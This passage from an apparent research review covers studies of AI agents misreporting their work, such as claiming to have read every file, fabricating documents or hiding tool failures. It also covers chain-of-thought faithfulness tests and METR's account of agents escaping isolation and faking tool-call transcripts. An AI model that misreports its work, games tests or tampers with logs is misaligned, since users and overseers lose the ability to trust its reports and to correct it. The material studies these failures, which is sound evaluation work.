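Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could not determine how often agents make false claims, because their model judge accepted too many false claims as true. Smyth and colleagues avoided most of this problem by studying claims about which files the agent has read, which ordinary code can check. Their set of tests, OverclaimBench, gives the clearest figures so far on false reports, though only for long file reviews.

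### The OverclaimBench tasks

In each of the five tasks, an agent reviews a collection of files and writes a one-page brief. Before running any agents, Smyth and colleagues planted serious defects in each collection and recorded which lines a reader must see to find them.

| Task | Files | Planted defects | Example of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 | The service stores full card numbers |
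| Review of a cloud infrastructure setup | 100 | 1 | A fraud alarm triggers no response |
| Release check of a payments service | 221 | 4 | A batch request checks permission for only the first account |
| Check of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 | A proof contains a wrong step |
| Work plan from a software team's backlog | 519 | 3 | A backup job reports success while failing |

Nothing in these tasks is broken or missing, so an agent could complete all of them. Each collection fits in the context window of every one of the commercial models. The proofs would fill 76 percent of the smallest window, and each of the other collections would fill at most 27 percent.

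Smyth and colleagues tested eight commercial models, each in its own company's harness, and four open-weight models in Claude Code. Each model did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. In the prompts, the researchers asked each agent to say how it had scoped its review and put no pressure on it to look thorough.

After each run, code searched the tool results that had reached the model for lines that occur in only one file of the collection. A file counted as touched if at least one such line appeared. A text search that returned one such line from a 200-line file was therefore enough to count the whole file as touched, but a folder listing that showed only the file's name was not. If any files were untouched, Claude Opus 4.8 read the agent's final reply and report, along with the list of touched and untouched files, and judged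 whether the agent had admitted the gap, failed to disclose it, or falsely claimed to have read everything.

### What the agents claimed

Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs, or 67.9 percent. They falsely claimed full coverage in 409 of these, didn't disclose the gap in 213 and disclosed it in 152. Smyth and colleagues call a report misleading if it falsely claims full coverage or doesn't disclose the gap. By that definition, 80.4 percent of the reports on incomplete reviews were misleading.

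| Model | Incomplete reviews | Gap admitted | Gap undisclosed | False claim | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 83% |
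| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 95% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96% |

Models with similar totals could mislead in different ways. Grok-4.6 made eight false claims but did not disclose the gap 54 times, while Claude Fable 5 did nearly the reverse. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the text claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read them all "in full".

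Agents missed 720 of 1,237 defects (58 percent) when they falsely claimed a complete review, compared with 342 of 1,055 (32 percent) when they did not. The share of defects missed was about 1.8 times as high, but this doesn't mean that the false claims caused the misses. Agents reported 83 percent of defects when all the lines needed to find them had reached the model, and 2 percent otherwise. They mostly missed defects because they had not read the relevant lines, and the false claims hid this from the user. The figures combine all tasks and models, so differences between these may also account for some of the ratio.

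### Requiring and forbidding subagents

An agent can cover more files by handing some to subagents, but it may also pass on the subagents' claims without checking them. Smyth and colleagues tested six Claude and GPT models in another 1,200 runs. The prompt required the agent to use subagents for substantial parts of the review in half of the runs and forbade subagents in the other half.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
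|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Incomplete reviews with a false claim | 60.5% | 50.3% |
| Incomplete reviews with a misleading report | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Misleading reports fell from 276 in the 600 runs without subagents to 183 in the 600 runs with them. With delegation, agents would therefore mislead users less often overall, but when they did miss a file, they would almost never say so. The last row makes delegating agents look less honest, but it covers only the reviews that stayed incomplete, and delegation changed which ones those were. Claude Opus 5, for instance, left 28 reviews incomplete without subagents and six with them. Within each family, the more capable models were no better at disclosing gaps.

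### How far the design can be trusted

The rule for touched files favors the agents. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8 percent had read less than half of the lines. GPT-5.6-sol wrote that it had read all 240 proofs after seeing 57 percent of their lines, and Smyth and colleagues counted that review as complete. The rule could be unfair to an agent that searches every file for a dangerous command, because the search returns no lines from a file without the command, and that file counts as untouched. But such an agent can describe its method, as Claude Opus 5 did in one release check when it said it had read about 100 files in full and run targeted searches on the other 120.

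The judge's task was easier than in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study, because code had already established which files the agent touched. Smyth and colleagues ran the judge eight times on every incomplete review, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91 percent of cases. Most disagreements were over whether a report made a false claim or only left the gap undisclosed, which doesn't affect the 80.4 percent figure. The judge could still be biased toward Claude Opus 5, the model with the lowest rate of misleading reports, because the same company made both. The tasks may be biased in the other direction, because Smyth and colleagues developed them mainly by trying them on Claude Opus.

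A good review doesn't need to cover every file, either. An experienced engineer with one afternoon to check a payments service would look for risky code and skip the files that only define constants, so the 67.9 percent is not a failure rate. But the false claims are still false, even when a good review didn't require reading every file. In another release check, Claude Opus 5 wrote "I read all 221 modules" and added that this was not a sample. It had not opened 46 of them, including one with a defect that it missed.

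Whether the undisclosed gaps count as misreporting is more debatable. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it had "evaluated the 210 issue packets" after touching 24 of the 519 files in them. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but it had read lines from only 136. Some readers would take these phrases to mean a full reading and others would not. The prompts asked for a statement of scope, so leaving out the gaps is hard to excuse. Still, the safer figure to quote is 52.8 percent, the share of incomplete reviews with an outright false claim.

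Smyth and colleagues also chose large, scattered collections partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, so their rates apply to long, tedious reviews. An agent with only eight configuration files to check, as in the invented run, would probably make false claims less often.

### Impossible tasks, failed tasks and real sessions

Every OverclaimBench task could be completed, but *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models from 2025 or earlier on 200 tasks that agents could not complete as asked. When the tool for reading a file was broken, the agents gave an answer without reporting the problem in 62.5 percent of runs on average. When they were asked to find, save and analyze an online document that did not exist, in 45 percent of runs they made up the document and saved it without any hint that it was invented. One agent gave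 a specific dose for the blood thinner Xarelto after its log recorded "Dose found: None".

Guo and colleagues call this deception, but their definition covers any report that makes the work look more successful than the record shows, whatever the reason. Many of their tasks also required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which leaves little room to report a failure. When they dropped this requirement for three models, the share of unreported failures fell by 22.5 to 40 percentage points but remained between 47.5 and 72.5 percent.

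Advani studied customer-service agents on tasks that they could complete. The agents failed in 1,730 of 9,876 runs, and in 616 of those failures (36 percent) they claimed success in their closing message. The share was 45 to 48 percent for airline and shopping tasks but only 3 percent for telecom tasks, in which the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently. Agents may make fewer false claims when the customer can check, but only one set of tasks allowed this, and it could differ from the others in many other ways.

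In a second set of tasks, which involved personal apps such as payment and music apps, Advani found false success in 75.8 percent of the failed runs in which the agent had recorded whether it succeeded. This figure excludes two agent designs that always record success.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 real coding sessions for moments when a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. A language model found 16,118 such episodes, and 22.58 percent of them involved an inaccurate account of the agent's own work. In one, a developer asked the agent to check item by item that a task was finished. The agent reported that all ten parts were in place, but the new feature failed when the developer first tried it because the database lacked a column.

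That percentage comes to roughly 3,640 episodes, or about 18 per 100 sessions, though one session can contain several. Tang and colleagues could count a false claim only if a developer noticed it and objected in the chat, so the true number must be higher. Over a quarter of the sessions come from SWE-chat, the collection that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used, so the two studies are not fully independent.

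Two smaller investigations found false or incomplete reports. Smyth and colleagues recount that in 2025 the research lab Transluce found that an early version of OpenAI's o3 model claimed to have taken actions it had no means of taking. Yang, Lu and colleagues ran a file monitor outside the agents' reach and compared its logs with the agents' final reports in the 62 trials where planted code had run. In 49 of them, the report did not mention the problem. In three others, the agent mentioned it but denied that the code had run, although in one of those trials the logs recorded 19 runs.

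### What developers and METR have found

AI companies now check whether a model falsely claims to have completed work before they release it, and publish some of the results in system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and risks. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model must summarize a prepared record of coding work that contains failures a user would probably miss. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed Anthropic's (2026) system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, reports that Fable 5 wrote a dishonest summary in 4.6 percent of cases, compared with 65.2 percent for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6.

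Yet Fable 5 falsely claimed full coverage in 39 of its 53 incomplete OverclaimBench reviews. Both results can be right, because the failures in Anthropic's test are in the text the model has to summarize, whereas a file the agent never opened leaves nothing in the text to notice. A good score on summaries may therefore be weak evidence that a model's claims of coverage are accurate.

Anthropic also reviewed how Mythos 5 behaved in everyday work inside the company. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a commentary on the card, describes 886 sessions and six patterns of failure. The model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts.

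Smyth and colleagues summarize the main findings from OpenAI and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors the company found in coding work. METR reported in May 2026 that agents cheated more on its hardest tasks, and that some fabricated accomplishments or presented them misleadingly.

Checking an agent's report against its logs can fail if the agent has tampered with the logs. A METR report from August 2026 describes OpenAI agents that were supposed to run in isolation but broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. Some of them expected the test's scorer to inspect their transcripts and tried out ways of tampering with them. METR found clear signs of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. Without a separate record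 of what the agent did, an auditor who relied on one of those transcripts would find support for actions that never happened.

### Why the rates cannot be pooled

The main figures from these studies range from about 23 to 79 percent, but they measure different things.

| Study | What counts as a misreport | Counted among | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | An inaccurate account that a developer challenged | Episodes in which a developer objected | 22.6% |
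| Advani | A closing message that announces success | Failed customer-service tasks | 35.6% |
| Smyth and colleagues | A false claim to have read everything | Reviews with an untouched file | 52.8% |
| Guo and colleagues | An answer that doesn't mention the broken tool | Tasks with a broken file-reading tool | 62.5% |
| Yang, Lu and colleagues | A final report that leaves out the problem | Trials in which planted code ran | 79% |

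The choice of denominator alone can change a rate severalfold. Advani's 616 false successes are 35.6 percent of the failures but only 6.2 percent of all runs. The 409 false claims in OverclaimBench are 52.8 percent of the incomplete reviews and 35.9 percent of all runs.

The studies also count different kinds of error. In OverclaimBench, a false claim contradicts the agent's own tool calls. In Advani's study, it contradicts the final state of a database, and the agent may have had no sign that anything was wrong. Tang and colleagues count both kinds, but only if somebody complained. Neither an average nor a ranking of the five shares would be meaningful, since a model could do well in one setting and badly in another. GPT-5, for example, failed to mention a broken reading tool in 62.5 percent of Guo and colleagues' tasks, but it never hid that a document did not exist.

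None of these studies measures how often an ordinary session ends with a false claim, which is what a user would most like to know. They do show that when work has gone wrong or remains unfinished, agents' reports often hide it.

### Possible causes

Lost context, where the record of a model's actions drops out of the text it works from, is an unlikely explanation for the false reports in OverclaimBench, because the files fitted easily into the commercial models' limits in four of the five tasks. It also cannot explain why an agent that had opened one proof claimed 240. Tang and colleagues attributed only 4.3 percent of all their episodes to lost context, but this is weak evidence about false reports in particular, because they couldn't determine the cause of nearly half of those reports.

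A related explanation fits better, which is that the agent may have the record but nothing in it points out the gap. An agent that has opened 450 of 519 files gets no message about the other 69, and would have to compare two long lists to find them. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) supports this. Agents that were explicitly told a tool had failed reported the failure honestly, and most of the fabrication occurred when they would have had to infer it. But in Guo and colleagues' study, agents hid tool failures even though the broken tools returned error messages. That study's older models and fixed answer formats may account for some of the difference. In Yang, Lu and colleagues' trials, the agent's own text had noted a risk in 46 of the 62 cases, but only 13 final reports mentioned it, so missing information can't explain most of those omissions.

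Unverified claims from subagents are a smaller source of error. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, as Smyth and colleagues quote it, says the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". But when Smyth and colleagues forbade subagents, 81 percent of incomplete reviews were still misleading. In the main experiment, the three GPT-5.6 models never delegated, yet they had the highest rates of misleading reports.

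Models may also have learned to write the kind of report that normally follows a finished job. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that reports resemble the plan more when the work departs from it, which would fit this explanation. A result from Smyth and colleagues would fit it too. They gave a model a single proof with a faulty step and asked it to sign the proof off. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form without mentioning the change. It also claimed that every step had a justification, although the faulty one had none. Smyth and colleagues offer the interpretation that the model reconstructed a familiar argument instead of checking the one it was given. The model may have made the error while reading the proof, not while writing the report.

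Training could produce false reports by rewarding apparent success. Suppose an agent has read 60 of 100 files and a grader sees only its final report. If claiming to have read all 100 earns a higher score than admitting to 60, training will make the false claim more likely. Smyth and colleagues point out that the same behavior could develop even if training never rewarded a false claim. If the training tasks were so easy that agents always did the work they reported, a model that had learned to claim completion would score as well as one that had learned to complete the work, and the two would differ only on longer tasks.

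The most direct evidence for this cause comes from OpenAI, which attributed o3's false claims about its actions to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. Unlike outsiders, OpenAI can inspect its own training, but this is one company's account of one model. Other evidence is indirect. METR found that agents cheat most on the hardest tasks, as one would expect if success gets harder to achieve but stays easy to claim.

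Tang and colleagues found that inaccurate reports by coding agents made up a growing share of developers' complaints between February 2025 and April 2026, while the share about faulty code shrank. They suggest that training may reward working code more than honest reporting. However, complaints became rarer overall, so false reports may not have become more frequent. The growth in their share of complaints was also not statistically significant within either of the two types of coding tool they studied.

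Reward for apparent success is therefore the best supported of the proposed causes, but none of these studies tested it by changing the reward. A researcher could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, grading one on its final report alone and the other on both its report and the log. If the first copy made more false claims about equally incomplete work, the reward would be at least part of the cause.

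## Testing whether written reasoning led to the action

Even if the log of the invented run included the line "the expected value looks outdated" just before entry 8, the agent might have made the same edit to the test without writing that line. Or the line might have mattered but left out another influence, such as the wording of the request. Researchers test whether the text affected the action by changing the text and letting the model continue. They look for missing influences by planting one and checking whether it appears in the written reasoning.

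### Planting a hint

Most hint tests use multiple-choice questions, because a changed answer is easy to detect. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, followed four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong answer. One hint attributes that answer to a Stanford professor.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer.
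4. Count how many of the chains in these cases acknowledge the hint.

Some answers would have changed without the hint, because a model may answer the same question differently on a second try. A chain can't fairly be blamed for omitting a hint that had no effect. Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 questions with four options each, and the hint always names an option the model did not choose at first. With the hint, 200 answers switch to the hinted option, and 90 of those chains mention the hint. Another 40 answers switch to one of the two remaining options, which the hint can't explain. That is 20 per option, so about 20 of the 200 switches to the hinted option were probably chance too. If none of those 20 chains mention the hint, the calculation is:

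```
uncorrected rate = 90 / 200        = 45%
chance switches  = 40 / 2          = 20
corrected rate   = 90 / (200 − 20) = 50%
```

The correction matters more for a weak hint. If only 30 answers had switched to the hinted option and nine chains had mentioned the hint, the correction would raise the rate from 30 to 90 percent, but the new rate would be based on only about ten switches attributable to the hint. Young's main measure omits this correction, treating every switch to the hinted answer as an effect of the hint. Young set the models to always choose the most likely next fragment of text, which removes most random variation, but any added sentence can still change a close decision.

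### Editing the reasoning

The editing tests come mainly from Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. In the simplest, the researcher cuts the chain short and makes the model answer at once. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) adapts this test to score individual chains. For an invented chain with four steps, the results might be:

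| Text the model receives | Answer |
|---|---|
| The question only | A |
| Step 1 | A |
| Steps 1 and 2 | B |
| Steps 1 to 3 | B |
| Steps 1 to 4 | B |

Here the answer changes at step 2, and the last two steps make no difference to it.

Other edits to the reasoning test different things. Replacing steps with dots tests whether the model benefits from their content or only from the extra computation it can do while producing more text. Inserting a mistake tests whether the model carries the mistake through to its answer. Paraphrasing tests whether the exact wording encodes information that a reader would miss. Lanham and colleagues paraphrased the beginning of each chain of reasoning and let the model write the rest. The models usually returned to their original answers more often as the paraphrased passages got longer. This should not have happened if the original wording had contained a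 hidden code, so any such code contributed little.

A developer could test the line before entry 8 in the same way, by replacing it with "the expected value is correct" and letting the agent continue from there 50 times. If the agent edited the test about as often as in 50 runs with the original line, the line probably had little influence on the edit.

An unchanged result is hard to interpret, however, because the model may notice an inserted mistake and correct it, or two steps may each be enough to produce the answer. Debrief, the program that explained a simulated pilot's decisions, would have had the same problem with two independent reports that an aircraft was hostile. A changed result shows that the text has influence, but the text may still be incomplete or false. *RFEval* (2026) therefore counts reasoning as faithful only if the reasoning and the answer support the same position,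 and adding contrary reasoning changes the position of the later reasoning or the answer.

### From the first tests to twelve open models

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that models' answers could follow cues that their chains of thought never mentioned, such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers in the example questions. Lanham and colleagues found that the influence of the chain varied greatly between tasks and that it also varied with model size. According to *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, a model with 13 billion parameters depended on its chain more than smaller and larger models of the same family. A large model may be able to answer an easy question without writing anything down.

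Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave hint tests to models trained to reason at length. Young reports that when a hint had changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 percent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent.

Young extended this to 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. Young scored the 10,276 cases in which a hint of one of the five text-based kinds had apparently changed the answer. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of these cases. Rates ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and were not strongly related to model size.

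DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent, almost twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and different scoring could all have contributed. Scoring alone can have a very large effect, as Young shows in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026). In that paper, three methods scored the same 10,276 cases:

- A program that searched for phrases such as "the professor suggested" found an acknowledgement in 74.4 percent.
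- The same program, followed by a vote among three language models on the chains it had not matched, found one in 82.6 percent.
- A single judge, Claude Sonnet 4, found one in 69.7 percent. Its instructions were to accept a chain only if the answer depended on the hint.

The table compares the second and third methods for each kind of hint.

| What the hint tells the model | Search and vote | Single judge |
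|---|---|---|
| It gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| A data tag lists this as the answer key | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorization | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The gap between search and vote and the single judge is largest for the professor hint. A chain might read, "The professor suggests B. Let me work it out," and then give other reasons for B. The phrase search would accept this chain because it mentions the professor, but a strict judge would reject it because its argument doesn't depend on the professor's opinion. For this hint, search and vote accepted 883 chains that the single judge rejected, while the single judge accepted only two that search and vote rejected.

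The scoring method also changes the ranking of the models. Qwen3.5-27B came first with search and vote and seventh with the single judge. Young did not check the verdicts against human labels, so it is unclear which method is more accurate. A rate of 70 percent in one study and 40 percent in another may therefore reflect different scoring as much as different models.

### Is an incomplete chain an explanation?

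Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, see value in chains of thought but want causal tests before anyone treats them as explanations. If a hint changed the answer and the chain gives only other reasons, a reader who trusts the chain will be wrong about what produced the answer. Barez and colleagues estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also presented them as a way to interpret the model. The share was 63 percent for papers on autonomous systems, though this figure is based on only 27 papers.

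Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that a hint test can misclassify an incomplete chain of thought as unfaithful. A short text has to leave out much of what happened in a large network, so a chain that omits the hint may still accurately describe other parts of the process.

Researchers ran hint tests on three small models, and at least 80 percent of the chains of thought behind switched answers did not mention the hint. They then ran other tests on the chains that omitted it. Replacing the chain with three dots changed the answer in more than 20 percent of cases in many settings, and in up to 60 percent in some. With two larger models, the figure reached 72 percent in one setting. Where the answer changed, the chain had influenced it without mentioning the hint.

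Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains for each question and calculated the probability that at least one of *k* chains would mention the hint. For the professor hint, this probability reached nearly 90 percent for gemma-3-4b-it with 16 chains, but stayed below 50 percent for the other two small models. It barely rose for hints in data tags or in marks beside the answers. They conclude that many chains that don't mention the hint are incomplete, since the same model can mention it on another try.

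This evidence is weaker than it may seem. If each chain had only a 10 percent chance of mentioning the hint, 16 independent chains would include at least one mention 81 percent of the time (1 − 0.9^16). But a user normally reads only one chain, which would omit the hint nine times out of ten. The flat results for the other hints could mean that the chance of a mention was close to zero.

Their strongest evidence comes from *causal mediation analysis*, which separates the effect that a hint has through the chain from its direct effect on the answer. The researcher combines questions and chains from different runs and measures how likely the hinted answer becomes. With invented numbers:

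| Question | Chain | Probability of the hinted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | Written without the hint | 0.10 |
| With the hint | Written without the hint | 0.25 |
| Without the hint | Written with the hint | 0.45 |

The direct effect is 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15, and the effect through the chain is 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35. Zaman and Srivastava found that the professor hint had a clear effect through silent chains in all three small models and on all three question sets. For the data tag, which gives the answer outright, the direct effect was usually larger.

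A hint can change what the model writes, and that text can then change the answer, even if it never mentions the hint. Suppose the professor's opinion leads a model to write a physics argument for B, and the argument leads it to answer B. The chain of thought includes the argument but omits the opinion's influence on it. It might help a student check the physics, but it wouldn't tell a developer that removing the professor's opinion from the prompt would change the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and judging it for a given use, which fits this case better than a general verdict on chains of thought.

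METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) examines whether chains of thought contain enough information to monitor models in practice, and concludes that they might. METR suggests treating a chain as a scratchpad for long calculations or plans, not as an account of the model's thinking. A model can copy a hinted answer without writing out any reasoning, so hint tests may understate how informative chains are on harder tasks. METR also reports that Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found chains to be more faithful when the model needs them to complete the task.

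### When an agent needs its reasoning to act

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) tested agents on this kind of task in *Computation, Not Memory*. The agent must move unlocked log files to an archive and leave locked ones alone. It learns at the start which files are locked. Later messages report that a file's lock status has changed, but not whether the file is now locked, so the agent has to work that out from the history.

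Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, did much better when they reasoned before each command. Without reasoning, 22.8 percent of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one, compared with between 1.4 and 2.3 percent with reasoning. To find out why, Mouseli and Moayedi stopped saved runs just before a command and supplied different text. The table shows the share of attempts that broke the rule.

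| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 49% | 40% |
| Dots of the same length as the model's reasoning | 47% | 40% |
| Reasoning written for a different history | 82% | 40% |
| An accurate table of locks and locations | 32% | 16% |
| The model's own reasoning | 6% | 4% |

Each percentage comes from only 25 to 128 attempts, but the advantage of the model's own reasoning is large. The dots show that length alone doesn't explain this advantage. The accurate table also worked less well than the model's own reasoning, so knowing which files are locked is not enough to produce a safe command.

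They then made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked at the start, and swapped the reasoning between them. When the locked history kept its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B never moved the file in any of the 114 pairs. With the reasoning written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs, almost as often as when the file really was unlocked (45 pairs). The model's command depended on the written reasoning even when the history in the same prompt contradicted it.

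A reader could still misidentify which part of the text mattered. When Mouseli and Moayedi changed only the sentences about the lock, the decision to move the file changed in just one pair. The command seems to have followed the conclusion and the plan. The swap also had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B when the lock had changed during the run, so even in this one small task, the result doesn't hold for both models in every version.

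In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that moves through a grid to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They stopped the model, gpt-oss-20b, at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a direction. When they combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another, the model gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the direction that matched the reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the direction it had originally chosen for that prompt.

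They also measured when the preferred direction stopped changing, which was at a median of about halfway through the reasoning. In 752 of the 753 decisions where the text stated a choice at an identifiable point, the preference had settled before that point, by a median of 523 tokens (words or parts of words). Cutting off the second half of the reasoning in a typical case would therefore leave the move unchanged, and an editing test could wrongly suggest that the agent didn't need its reasoning.

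Later text could still redirect the agent. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence saying that the second most likely direction was correct. This changed the preferred direction in every case where the model gave its eventual choice a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5 percent of cases where that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preferred direction in 9.6 percent of cases.

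### Telling omission from falsehood

A chain of thought is incomplete if it leaves out an influence but the reasons in it are real. It is false if it contains a denial of an influence, an invented fact or a reason that made no difference. A hint test that only counts mentions of the hint cannot distinguish the two, because a chain that omits the hint may contain either real or invented reasons.

Some falsehoods are visible in the text. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier tests in which models wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" and then gave answers that the hints had changed. Invented facts are also fairly easy to find if the log is good. For a false reason, the tester usually has to change the reason itself as well as the suspected hidden cause. For entry 8, the results could look like this:

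| Change to the run | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The request asks for a repair to the handler, not to "a failing test" | The agent stops editing the test | The chain left out the wording of the request |
| The request states that the expected value is correct | The agent stops editing the test | The stated reason was real |
| The request states that the expected value is correct | The agent still edits the test | The stated reason was probably false |

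The first two results together would suggest an incomplete chain, while the first and third would suggest a false one. The programmer would need to run each version many times, since the result of a single run could change by chance.

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, found a subtler failure in agents that played poker. Each agent wrote down its estimated chance of winning, the share of the pot it would have to pay to stay in, the rule it was using and its decision. The agents nearly always carried out their written decisions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 departed from its own in only 0.7 percent of cases. For comparison, Wang had a simple program guess the decision from phrases in the reasoning. This gave a figure of 26.4 percent, mostly because the program often picked an option that the agent had considered but not chosen.

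But the decision did not always follow from the rule. In one case, Haiku estimated a 42 percent chance of winning against a price of 16.7 percent, and wrote that it should raise if the difference was more than five points. It then called, citing the hand's "marginal strength". Of the 653 Haiku errors that Wang could analyze in full, 218 were of this kind, and all but one of those were too cautious. When Wang told the agent to apply the rule mechanically and add no caveats, the share of decisions with this fault fell from 13.9 to 6.8 percent. A tendency towards caution probably decided these cases, since the stated rule did not. Anyone who read only the rule and the numbers would get a false explanation of the call, though the remark about marginal strength hints at the real one.

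In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) created a hidden cause of a model's decisions inside the network. They first showed that a simple classifier could predict whether a model would call a tool from its internal activity before the model had written any reasoning. They then added a pattern to that activity to make a tool call more or less likely. At the strongest settings, this reversed 11 to 79 percent of decisions, depending on the model and the test, while a pattern from an unrelated task reversed none.

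In one case, a user asked a model to play the song "Baby Shark", but its only tool set the volume. The model normally explained that it couldn't play music. With the added pattern, it reasoned that the user might want the song, that the available function was for volume, and that the correct action was therefore to set the volume to 100. The researchers knew that adding the pattern had caused the tool call, so the model's reasoning was at best a product of the same change.

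The written argument may still have affected the decision. The researchers kept adding the pattern while the model wrote, so the pattern could have shaped the text, which could then have shaped the decision. Qwen3-4B was easier to steer when it reasoned first. In one test, the strongest setting produced unwanted tool calls in 62 percent of cases with reasoning and 29 percent without. Written reasoning can therefore help cause an action and still give a misleading account of the reason for it.

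### Cues from tools and reasoning that users cannot see

Agents get much of their information from files, emails and web pages, whereas most hint tests put the cue in the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) compared the two placements in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...*. In one scenario, a user asks about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the same text revealing the user's political views appears either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call.

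All 15 models tested were less likely to write that they were adapting the answer to the user's views when the material came from a tool than when it came from the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. For seven models, an instruction to name the source of all relevant information narrowed a related gap in how often they followed the cue without acknowledging it. For four of those seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models became less open about cues in the user's message.

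Chance agreement may account for some of these results. Gema and colleagues kept only cases where the model did not commit to a side without the cue, but each topic had just two sides, and answers matched the cue only 43 to 58 percent of the time. Some answers would have matched anyway, leaving no influence for the written reasoning to acknowledge. This would lower the acknowledgement rate most where the cue was weakest, so it may have lowered the rate more for cues from tools, which models followed somewhat less often. The models also gave opinions instead of taking actions, and the researchers wrote the tool calls for them. Still, the result suggests that a coding agent whose written reasoning reliably acknowledges the user's instructions may not acknowledge a misleading comment in a file.

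Users often see only a summary of a model's reasoning, or just the final answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young searched the reasoning and the answers separately for words connected with the hint. These words appeared in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. The search was crude, and the prompt asked only for one of four options, so there was little reason to mention the hint in the answer. Even so, a user who saw only the answers would have missed most of the models' acknowledgements of the hint.

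An outside tester who sees only summaries of a model's reasoning can still change the prompt and count the resulting actions. But tests that edit the reasoning require access to the full text and a way to make the model continue from an altered version. Mouseli and Moayedi, Okcu and colleagues, and Zaman and Srivastava all used models they could download. If a commercial agent returns only summaries, the company that runs the model may be the only one able to do the editing tests.

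## Testing explanations given after the action

The programmer in the invented run asks, "Why did you change the test?" after the edit is finished. The model can base its answer on the transcript, which holds the request, the commands, their results and perhaps some reasoning written before the edit. It can also use what its training text contained about how people usually explain such edits, and it may have some access to its own internal state. A language model represents each fragment of text as long lists of numbers, called *activations*, and can draw on the activations for earlier fragments while it writes new ones. Traces of what led to the edit could therefore still be available, unless the harness has replaced that part of the conversation with a summary or a different model answers.

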